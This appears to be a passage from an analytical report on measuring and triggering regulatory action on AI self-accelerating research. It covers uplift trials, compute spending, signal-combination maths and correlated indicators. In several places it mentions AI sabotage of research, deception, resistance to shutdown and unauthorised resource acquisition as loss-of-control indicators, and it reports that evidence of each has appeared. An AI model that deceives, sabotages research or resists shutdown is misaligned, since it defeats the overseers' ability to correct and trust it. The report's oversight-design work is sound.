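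That result is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, and METR's later data suggested that developers had started to gain from AI. But the experiment was becoming hard to run because more developers refused to do some tasks without AI. METR began to change the design, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions another approach, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This compares two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. A series of such trials could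 in principle link each model to the last. If the next model gave a 1.5x speedup over Fable 5, the speedup over Opus 4.6 would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7x. But the errors would also compound, and making a script faster is the kind of checkable work that suits AI best.

OpenAI has a more direct source, a record of the tasks that its researchers hand to agents. The agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. These tasks are real work, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give a better model harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the agents do much more. The rate can also rise only because researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

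Toner and colleagues would therefore also track the size and sophistication of the tasks. They suggest recording how often people have to step in and what fraction of improvements would merit naming an AI as first author. All of these measures change at about the same time as the work does, so they give a signal later than capability tests but before most of the effect on new models.

### What companies spend on AI labour

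If AI does more of the research, companies will run more AI, and their bills should rise. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. The figure is concrete and hard to confuse with enthusiasm for AI, but it would halve if OpenAI halved its list prices, even if the agents did the same work.

Chan and colleagues would instead measure how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal agents, and serving customers. A shift towards internal agents could be a sign of automation, and comparing their compute with customer use helps to separate automation from company growth. Efficiency gains can obscure this shift too, because if agents come to need a third of the compute for the same job, they can do twice the work on two-thirds of their previous compute.

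Another measure is the capital share, which is compute spending on research divided by all research spending, including salaries. It should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it can also rise without any automation. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 75%. If the price of compute rises by half, the same compute costs $9 billion and the share rises to 82%. A single large training run can also raise the share.

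The number of human researchers is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues note that people may become more valuable just before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive. A company that is about to automate its research might therefore still be hiring, when one would expect its headcount to fall. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over the work quickly, companies might bypass their researchers before hiring and firing changed.

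Toner and colleagues say that all such evidence from inside companies may reveal a change only after it has happened. Spending may be a partial exception, since companies also buy compute for what they expect AI to do next.

### How fast models improve

Signals that track the pace of improvement come closest to measuring the danger. METR used one of these, a capability index, to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A doubling in points per month is a doubling of progress only if every point represents the same amount of improvement, which nobody can directly verify.

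An index also has the same gaps as its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four metrics, but that these three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and companies have trained hardest. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. For the fourth metric, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

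Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It comes from the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, and it doesn't rely on benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI published, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of this loss measured on its own code. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

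A company can measure pretraining loss while a model is still in training, before the finished model's scores are available. But loss covers only the first stage of training. The reasoning models behind the acceleration that Epoch AI found owe their gains mostly to later stages, so pretraining loss would not have reflected most of those gains. A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in useful research, and extra compute lowers loss whether or not AI contributed to the improvement.

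Estimates of algorithmic efficiency separate software from compute, but they vary with the compute budget at which efficiency is measured. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small compute budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. So a company that only scales up its training can appear to have made a burst of new discoveries.

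### Which signals anyone publishes

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Four of them concern only oversight, meaning whether people can still catch errors or sabotage in AI-generated research. These four indicate little about speed, but they matter because the same speedup is more dangerous in a company that can no longer check its own work.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Public data cited in March 2026 |
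|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Many, from companies and outside testers |
| AI alone, people alone and both together on the same tasks | Moderate | A few related studies |
| Share of sabotage attempts that oversight catches in tests | Low to moderate | Related tests, perhaps unlike real company systems |
| Tests for behaviour that developers did not intend, such as sabotage | High | Results from several companies |
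| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Outside estimates |
| Staff surveys on AI use and speedup | High | Some results from Anthropic |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | None |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | None |
| Defects in AI-generated research work | Low to moderate | None from AI companies |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | None, though some companies are building detectors |
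| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Partial headcounts from sites such as LinkedIn |
| Division of compute among activities | Moderate to high | Outside estimates based on spending |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | None |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | None |

Companies have less reason to publish the figures missing from the empty rows than a good benchmark score, which helps to sell the product. Difficulty doesn't explain the gaps very well, since the capital share needs only simple accounting, and a company that runs agents must already have decided what they may do without approval. So outsiders mostly see capability tests, which give early but ambiguous signals, and much less of what AI is doing inside companies. OpenAI's figures on tasks, spending and loss filled in a little of this in November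 2026.

CSET's workshop produced a separate list, also of fourteen indicators. Toner and colleagues rate three as both especially valuable and easy to collect now: performance on long tasks, measurements of research progress such as the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. They rate three others as especially valuable but harder to collect: performance on messy tasks, the ability to learn new facts and skills on the fly, and the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI.

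Another three signals are easy but less valuable: benchmarks for engineering, benchmarks for running experiments, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. That gap might widen if a company found its model more useful for research than for sale. The remaining five are benchmarks for ideas, benchmarks for strategy, research spending, employment patterns, and whether new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing.

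Chan and colleagues stress how subjective researchers' impressions are, while the workshop rated them among the best evidence available. A researcher's "12x" is not very reliable as a number, but the researcher probably knows before anyone else which jobs still need a person. Toner and colleagues also found that access to nearly all of this evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, which may share selectively to attract investment.

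### One speedup, several numbers

Even accurate signals can't be compared directly, because the same acceleration produces a different multiple on each. For example, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes perhaps a tenfold uplift.

The first step of that estimate is the software speedup. Compute and software multiply each other's effect, so their growth rates add. Write *c* for the normal growth rate of compute, *s* for that of software and *m* for the software speedup needed if compute keeps growing at its old rate. Then:

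*c* + *m* × *s* = 2 × (*c* + *s*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*s*

*m* is 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed two-thirds. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

Cotra uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas to convert a software speedup of 2x to 3x into an uplift of 4x to 9x. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, software progress is proportional to the square root of each, so the uplift must be the square of the software speedup.

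The further rise to about 10x happens because the human workforce grows no faster than before. As the easy ideas run out, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new rate of progress.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the Cobb-Douglas step is especially sensitive to the share of software progress attributed to labour. If labour counted for 60% instead of half, a 2.5-fold software speedup would need an uplift of only about 4.6x. If it counted for 40%, a threefold speedup would need nearly 16x. Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but many other survey answers would also have fitted a range this wide.

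By late 2026, a single company could plausibly be at 2x on overall progress, 2.5x to 3x on software and 10x on uplift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's estimates to calculate a figure of 1.7x for the part of the speedup at Anthropic that is due to AI. If a dashboard set every warning level at 2x, staff surveys would trigger a warning long before the pace of progress had doubled.

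Measures of AI's share of the work have a different flaw: they barely change when the possible speedup grows most. Suppose AI does its share of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, research can then go at most 10 times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% adds only four points to the share but raises the limit fivefold. Chan and colleagues raise the same worry about their own metrics. Automation might look nearly complete for a long time while one human task, such as setting research directions, holds back progress. When AI takes over that task, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics hardly change.

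### How long a doubling takes to show up

Rates of progress have a delay built in, because it takes several readings to tell a new trend from noise. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 1 point a month, and each monthly reading has a typical random error of 2 points. Then progress doubles, to 2 points a month. An analyst fits a straight line through the readings taken since the change. With *n* readings, the standard error of the slope is:

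2 / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)

The standard error is 0.63 with five readings and 0.48 with six. The new slope is 1 point a month above the old one, so the analyst needs six readings before the difference exceeds two standard errors, a common test for treating a change as real. By then the index has gained 12 points in six months, which would have taken a year at the old rate.

Detecting the change would probably be harder in practice, because the example assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly and knows when to start looking. Even then, six readings give only slightly better than even odds of detecting the change, because chance can also lower the measured slope. Eight readings raise the odds to about 90%, but by the eighth the index has gained 16 points. If readings come every three months instead, the analyst needs three of them, and by the third the index has gained 18 points.

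Halving the error of each reading shortens the wait only from six readings to four. Requiring a difference of only one standard error also shortens it to four, but the trigger would then give a false alarm in about one in six checks when nothing had changed.

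## How can several signals be turned into one decision?

The same set of signals can produce a trigger that almost never misses a dangerous period or one that almost never gives a false alarm, depending on the rule used to combine them.

Take the regulator who checks four readings every quarter: rate of progress, research-task scores, staff-reported speedup and AI agents' share of compute. A signal "fires" when its reading is above its warning level. Suppose each signal fires in 80% of dangerous quarters (its hit rate) and 10% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the signals err independently. Real signals probably don't, since several depend on the same models and tests.

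### Counting signals

The most cautious rule is to act if any one signal fires. This rule misses a dangerous quarter only when all four signals miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so its hit rate is 0.998. But a safe quarter passes without an alarm only if none of the four signals fires, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.344, more than three times that of a single signal.

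Requiring all four signals cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, but it also cuts the hit rate to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.410, so the trigger misses more than half of all dangerous quarters.

Between these extremes are rules that require *k* signals out of *n*. If each signal fires with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them fire is:

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

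Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signals out of *n*. Under the three-out-of-four rule, exactly one signal can fail to fire in four ways, so the chance of this in a dangerous quarter is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.410. Adding the 0.410 chance that all four fire gives a hit rate of 0.819. The same sum with *p* = 0.1 gives a false alarm rate of 0.004.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real, if one quarter in ten is dangerous |
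|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 0.800 | 0.100 | 47% |
| Any one of four | 0.998 | 0.344 | 24% |
| Two of four | 0.973 | 0.052 | 67% |
| Three of four | 0.819 | 0.004 | 96% |
| All four | 0.410 | 0.0001 | over 99% |

Warning only when at least three of four signals fire catches slightly more dangerous quarters than relying on a single signal, and gives about one twenty-seventh as many false alarms. This is the best argument for having several signals, since adjusting one signal's warning level would not normally improve both rates at once.

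However, requiring three of four signals gives a higher hit rate than using one signal only if each signal's own hit rate is above about 0.77. If it were 0.7, the combined hit rate would be 0.65. Requiring two of four improves both the hit rate and the false alarm rate as long as each signal has a hit rate above 0.24 and a false alarm rate below 0.23.

Small false alarm rates also add up over repeated checks. If errors in different quarters are unrelated, a three-of-four rule has about a 12% chance of giving at least one false alarm over 36 safe quarters, or nine years. For a two-of-four rule, the chance is 86%. That might be tolerable if an alarm triggers an inspection, but few governments would accept it if an alarm halts a safe company.

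### Weighting signals by their reliability

Counting signals gives each one the same weight and leaves out how rare danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A likelihood-ratio score accounts for all of this.

In the example, a signal is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 times as likely to fire in a dangerous quarter as in a safe one, and 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 times as likely to stay quiet. When signals err independently, the regulator can multiply these ratios or, more easily, add their logarithms to get a score. A signal that fires adds ln 8 = +2.08 to the score, and one that stays quiet adds ln 0.22 = −1.50.

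| Signals that fire | Score | Chance that the quarter is dangerous, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | −2.4 | 1% |
| 2 | +1.2 | 26% |
| 3 | +4.7 | 93% |
| 4 | +8.3 | 99.8% |

Chair and Varshney (1986) derived this rule for networks of sensors in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. It is the best possible rule for combining yes-or-no signals if they err independently and their error rates are known. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that it also requires the prior probability of danger and the costs of mistakes. These determine the cut-off. The regulator should act when the score exceeds:

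ln (odds that the quarter is safe × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one quarter in ten is dangerous, the odds of safety are 9 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and the regulator should act when three signals fire. If a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, two signals are enough, and if it is more than about 100 times as bad, one is enough. If a false alarm is more than about 13 times as bad as a miss, the regulator should wait for all four. The best number of signals to require therefore depends on what action the trigger sets off.

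Weights matter most when some signals are much more reliable than others. Suppose the rate of progress has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, while the other three signals each have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.3. The rate of progress then adds 4.50 to the score if it fires and subtracts 2.29 if it doesn't. Each weak signal adds 0.69 or subtracts 0.56. If the rate of progress fires alone, the score is 2.8, above the cut-off of 2.2, but a regulator who required three signals would wrongly fail to act. If only the three weak signals fire, the score is −0.2, and the same regulator would wrongly act.

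But the regulator has to know the error rates, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion from which to estimate them. Engineers have a milder version of this problem. *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) describes a network in which a sensor's hit rate depends on its unknown distance from the target, so the designers count signals instead. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that counting signals gives the same ordering as the likelihood-ratio score if the signals err independently, are equally reliable, and fire more often in danger than in safety. So a regulator who thinks the signals are about equally reliable can count them without knowing exactly how reliable they are, but still needs some estimate of the error rates to choose how many signals to require.

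Reducing each reading to yes or no also discards information, as Abdelkader and colleagues stress. With a warning level of 2, a rate of progress of 2.03 triggers a warning and a rate of 1.97 doesn't, although the evidence is almost the same. The likelihood-ratio method can use the readings themselves. Suppose that readings average 1.2 in safe quarters and 2.0 in dangerous ones, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. Each reading then adds 5 × (reading − 1.6) to the score. A reading of 1.97 adds 1.85 and a reading of 2.03 adds 2.15, so the small difference has a small effect. The drawback is that the regulator has to estimate whole distributions instead of two rates. A compromise is to sort readings into three or four bands.

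### Averages and compensation

A composite indicator is usually a weighted average of the readings themselves, with a cut-off. The first step is to put the readings on a common scale, because a time horizon in hours and a share of compute in per cent can't sensibly be added. The usual method scales each indicator linearly so that its lowest expected value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

Even this step involves choices that can decide the outcome. Suppose the scale for uplift runs from 1x to 20x. If the scale is linear, an uplift of 12x reported by staff is 11/19 of the way up, or 0.58. If it is logarithmic, so that every doubling counts the same, the score is 0.83. With a warning level of 0.6, the same answer exceeds the level only on the logarithmic scale.

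Then comes the average. Suppose the four scaled readings are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the cut-off for the composite is 0.6.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 | No |
| Minimum | lowest reading | 0.10 | No |

These methods differ in how far a high reading on one indicator can make up for a low reading on another, which is called compensation. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, the geometric mean allows less, and the minimum allows none.

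The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) illustrates this with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the uneven country has a geometric mean of only 2.14. The geometric mean also responds more to changes in low scores. Raising one indicator from 1 to 2 increases the uneven country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising one from 6 to 7 increases the even country's by 4%.

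The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used both means for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. It used the arithmetic mean for twenty years. In 2010, *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar) proposed the geometric mean, and UNDP adopted it that year. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the change was meant to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives.

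The new formula caused a dispute. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from a development research institute at New York University, held the data fixed and found that changing only the formula substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. An opposing post, NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, argues that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its results. That is right, but it is much easier to do before the results are known. A company that learned it was above the threshold under one mean and below it under the other would find principled reasons to prefer the second.

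The geometric mean, if borrowed from this literature, can make a warning dashboard less sensitive to trouble because the scale runs in the opposite direction. In the Human Development Index a low reading is bad, so the geometric mean makes the index more sensitive to trouble. On a warning dashboard a high reading is bad, and one low reading can hold down the composite while three others are alarming. A reading of exactly zero would bring the composite to zero.

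Limiting compensation is still useful if the worry is that low readings will mask a high one. Suppose four danger readings are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, where the 0.9 might reflect agents taking over most of a company's research compute. Their arithmetic mean is 0.30, which looks reassuring. The designer can instead subtract each reading from 1 to get safety margins of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean of these margins is 0.52, which corresponds to a danger reading of 0.48. The strictest version uses the highest danger reading, 0.9, and is equivalent to acting when any one signal fires.

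Whether a low reading should compensate for high ones depends on whether the signals measure the same thing. If all four are rough measures of the same speedup, a low reading is evidence that the high ones are wrong and should count against them, as it does in the likelihood-ratio score. But if the signals track separate dangers, such as faster progress and weaker human oversight, a reassuring reading on one should not offset a worrying reading on the other.

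### What the weights really do

In an arithmetic mean, weights set the rate at which a change in one indicator offsets a change in another. If the first indicator has a weight of 40% and the second 20%, a fall of 0.1 in the first cancels a rise of 0.2 in the second. The first is not necessarily twice as important, as most people assume, because an indicator's influence on the result also depends on how widely it varies and how it correlates with the others.

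*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications explain 78% of the variation in the final rating, and teaching and administration explain under 2% each. The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to equal variance. But if teaching and administration are then correlated with each other at 0.7, each has almost three times as much influence as publications.

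They found the same problem in real indices. A 2008 university ranking gave the ratio of teachers to students a weight of 20%, but it had about 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators had weights from 11% to 33% but about the same influence, because they were closely correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In four of the five indices that used arithmetic means, no set of positive weights would have given the indicators the importance the designers had stated.

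When a dashboard combines several signals into one score, the most volatile signal can dominate it. If one of four equally weighted, uncorrelated readings has three times the standard deviation of each of the others, it accounts for 9 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 75% of the variance in the composite. A regulator could believe that the trigger relied on four kinds of evidence when it mostly tracked one benchmark.

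Designers can test how much the result depends on their choices. The OECD handbook applies five weighting methods to the same technology index, and South Korea's rank varies from second to sixth. Other indices are less sensitive to such choices. In *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on their readiness for AI that might be sentient, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean moved countries by only about one place on average.

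But a stable ranking is not enough for a trigger, which depends on whether a single score is above or below a cut-off. Suppose the readings are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With equal weights, the composite is 0.60. Moving five percentage points of weight from the lowest reading to the highest raises it to 0.63, and the reverse lowers it to 0.57. Nobody could defend one of these sets of weights over the others with much confidence, so if the cut-off is near 0.60, the composite is a poor basis for a halt. It would be reasonable to halt only if the composite is above the cut-off under every plausible set of weights.

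### Missing readings

Sooner or later a reading will be missing, perhaps because a benchmark has run out of hard tasks or a company has stopped surveying its staff. The rule needs to specify in advance how to handle a missing reading.

If the regulator requires three signals and only three are available, all three have to fire, and the hit rate drops from 0.819 to 0.8³ = 0.512. In effect, the regulator is treating the missing signal as quiet, much as Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Abdelkader and colleagues note that the required count has to change with the number of signals available. Requiring two out of three gives a hit rate of 0.896 and a false alarm rate of 0.028. The likelihood-ratio score needs no such change, because a missing signal adds nothing to it. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, it gives the same two-out-of-three rule.

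This works only if the reading is missing for reasons unrelated to danger. The OECD notes that rich households are less likely to report their income, and warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of gap. A company might likewise be slowest to report when its figures are worst. If readings go missing in 30% of dangerous quarters and 10% of safe ones, a blank is three times as likely in a dangerous quarter and should add ln 3 = +1.10 to the score. A simpler rule is to count an unexplained blank as a signal that has fired, which also gives the company a reason to report.

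Filling the gap with an estimate is riskier. The regulator could carry forward the last reading, but that reading will be out of date if things are changing fast. The regulator could instead predict the missing reading from the others, but the prediction adds no new evidence.

### Levels of alert and expert judgement

A trigger can have several levels. For example, a regulator could ask the company for an explanation when one signal fires, send inspectors when two fire, and order a halt when three do. These levels preserve more of the information in the signals than a single cutoff would, and they give everyone some warning that a halt may be coming.

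The levels can depend on the kind of evidence as well as the amount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* does this for a related danger, AI systems that people can no longer constrain. It adapts "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as an attack. Analysts list in advance the possible developments that would point to the threat, called *indicators*, and then look for evidence of each. An *indication* is documented evidence that one of these developments has happened. For self-acceleration, an indicator might be "AI agents choose research directions", and an indication might be a company's logs showing that agents chose a third of its experiments in October.

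The institute proposes seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It finds evidence that every one of them has already appeared, both in experiments and in products. A rule that acted on any one indicator would therefore be on permanently. The levels separate these cases by where the evidence comes from and how much of it there is:

| Level | Evidence |
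|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail, and there is harm at scale |

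Choosing an alert level depends heavily on judgements such as whether incidents are "isolated" or "widespread". It also depends on whether a level requires every item in its row or just one. If level 4 required every item, a well-concealed problem that had not yet done measurable harm would stay at level 3. If one item were enough, a single harmful case could raise the alert to level 4.

Other experts would not aggregate the signals. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where 20 specialists agreed on two thresholds. AI crosses the lower one when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. It crosses the higher one when agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. The paper suggests indicators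 for both, including the amount of code that agents write, controlled trials of uplift and the pace of algorithmic progress. But it offers no formula for combining them, and describes the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

For the higher threshold, Clymer and colleagues argue that predicting whether rapid improvement will continue takes varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. This is a serious objection to any fixed rule. If agents had just taken over the last research job that people still did, an expert who learned this could act on it at once, while a formula written two years earlier would not take it into account. But when experts may consider any evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they have weighed it fairly.

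The regulator could reduce this problem by asking each expert how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be if AI were dangerously accelerating its own development than if it weren't. These answers are likelihood ratios, which the regulator can combine in the same way as measured ones. If two unrelated findings get ratios of 8 and 3, together they multiply the odds of danger by 24. The numbers are still opinions, but others can see which ones most affected the conclusion and dispute them.

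### An inquiry first, restrictions later

A two-stage design uses a different rule for each response. The regulator opens an inquiry if any one signal is triggered, but restricts development only if several are.

With the four signals from the example, the inquiry stage would catch 99.8% of dangerous quarters, but it would also open a needless inquiry in about 12 of every 36 safe quarters. This is acceptable if an inquiry begins with a request for an explanation and a few days of work. If each inquiry meant sending a team into the company, requiring two signals would be better, since that would lead to about 2 needless inquiries in 36 safe quarters.

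An inquiry also produces new evidence, which a count of signals leaves out. Suppose inspectors with access to internal data correctly confirm 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly confirm 5% of safe ones, independently of the four signals. The regulator could restrict development at once if at least three signals fire, or if exactly two fire and the inspectors confirm the danger. The hit rate is 0.819 + 0.154 × 0.9 = 0.957, where 0.154 is the chance that exactly two signals fire in a dangerous quarter. The false alarm rate is 0.004 + 0.049 × 0.05 = 0.006. Requiring three signals without an inquiry would miss about four times as many dangerous quarters and avoid very few false alarms.

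Inquiries take time, however. METR's study of Anthropic lasted more than eleven weeks, and AI could advance a great deal in that time if progress were fast enough to justify a halt. That is why three signals should trigger restrictions before the inspectors report.

The signals also arrive at different times. If research-task scores cross their warning level in January, staff reports in April, compute use in July and the rate of progress in October, a rule that requires three signals can't take effect before July. If a harder research-task benchmark has replaced the old one by then and scores are low again, the first signal may have switched off, leaving only two in July. The rule therefore has to state how long a signal counts after it fires. A year would be enough in this example, although a longer period makes it more likely that old false alarms will be counted together with new ones.

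## How much do extra signals add when they share a source?

The 0.4% false alarm rate for the three-out-of-four rule depends on the four signals erring independently. If one mistake can set off several signals at once, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. A *common source* is anything that several indicators depend on, such as a dataset, a model, a company or an event. Indicators of AI self-acceleration have many common sources.

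### What overlap does to the arithmetic

Suppose the four signals work independently half the time and all repeat one common reading the other half. Each signal still fires in 80% of dangerous quarters and 10% of safe ones, so a regulator who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. But whenever the signals share a reading, one false reading sets off all four. The false alarm rate of the three-out-of-four rule rises from 0.4% to 5.2% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0037 = 0.052). The hit rate barely changes, at 81%.

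The effect on what a regulator should believe is even larger. Suppose the regulator starts with a 5% chance that the quarter is dangerous, and then all four signals fire:

| Relation between the signals | Four alarms multiply the odds of danger by | Resulting chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4,096 | 99.5% |
| Repeat a common reading half the time | 12 | 39% |
| Always copies of one reading | 8 | 30% |

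A single alarm would put the chance of danger at 30%, so in the half-shared case the other three alarms add only nine percentage points. If a fifth signal of the same kind also fired, the chance would fall slightly, to 37%, because five matching alarms are even more likely to be copies of one another. If the fifth signal had the same error rates but an entirely separate source, its alarm would raise the chance to 84%.

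In the half-shared case, three alarms and one quiet signal would justify 86%, more than four alarms would, because the disagreement proves that the signals are not copies this time. That result depends on the example's all-or-nothing sharing, but perfect agreement among normally noisy signals is still a reason to look for a common source.

Statisticians describe overlap with an *effective number of signals*, the number of independent signals whose average would be as precise as the average of the real ones. For *n* equally noisy signals whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, it is:

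*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In the half-shared case ρ is 0.5, so four signals count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. A hundred such signals would count as 1.98, and adding more could never raise the count above 2.

The theory of voting has a similar limit. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) drops the assumption of independence. A majority still does better than a typical single voter if the average correlation is low enough, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises. For example, if 101 voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is nearly always right. If they all copy one opinion half the time and err independently otherwise, the majority is right about 85% of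 the time, and adding more voters makes almost no difference.

### One company and one release

The most obvious common source is the company that a trigger is supposed to watch. Several estimates of how fast Anthropic was progressing in 2026 roughly agree, but two of them, the 1.7 in one of its system cards and METR's 1.9, come from the same index. METR's other inside evidence also came from Anthropic and included the company's own analyses of its speedup, according to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR could therefore check Anthropic's interpretation of the data much better than the data itself.

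Anthropic's capability index uses code adapted from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes a version of Anthropic's index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A dashboard with both indices would provide some separate evidence because their benchmarks differ, but a flaw in the shared method would affect both.

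A dashboard built only on Anthropic's models also could not have revealed that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

A single release can also move several readings at once. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the release raised growth in the company's index from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend changed with the earlier model Opus 4.5, or by a factor of 4.28 if it changed with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also reached the 52x speedup on Anthropic's training task, and its users reported the 4x uplift. A regulator tracking the rate of progress, research-task scores and staff-reported speedup could therefore have received three warnings from one release.

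After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If that is right, the three alarms would have been a poor reason to think that AI was already driving the acceleration. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend line.

Some indicators are calculated directly from others. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump in the index into an estimated time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable way to make the jump easier to understand, but a dashboard that listed both the index and the 87 hours would count one measurement twice.

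### AI graders and like-minded staff

AI systems increasingly help with the measurement too. For example, METR used Anthropic's models in its study of Anthropic. Naam, who is sceptical of the capability charts, reportedly used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Opus made mistakes, because one of the converted scores differs from the published score.

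If the same model does research and grades it, one blind spot can cause errors in both the work and the grade. This is probably a small problem where a computer can check the answer. It is more serious for tasks that require judgement. METR's tests found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. A regulator would do well to keep human graders for those tasks, though they are slower and cost more.

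Survey answers also share sources of error. The 130 answers behind Anthropic's 4x figure came from an opt-in poll on its internal Slack. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25x uplift, which may have shifted everyone's answers in the same direction. Colleagues also use the same tools and hear the same success stories. If the errors in their answers have a correlation of only 0.2, 130 answers provide as much information as 4.9 independent ones, and 1,000 answers would provide as much as 5.0.

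The changes METR wanted in an earlier Anthropic survey included a larger sample and better framing. A larger sample would do almost nothing about beliefs that respondents share. Better framing could do more, because it removes an error that affects every respondent.

### Benchmarks mostly rise together

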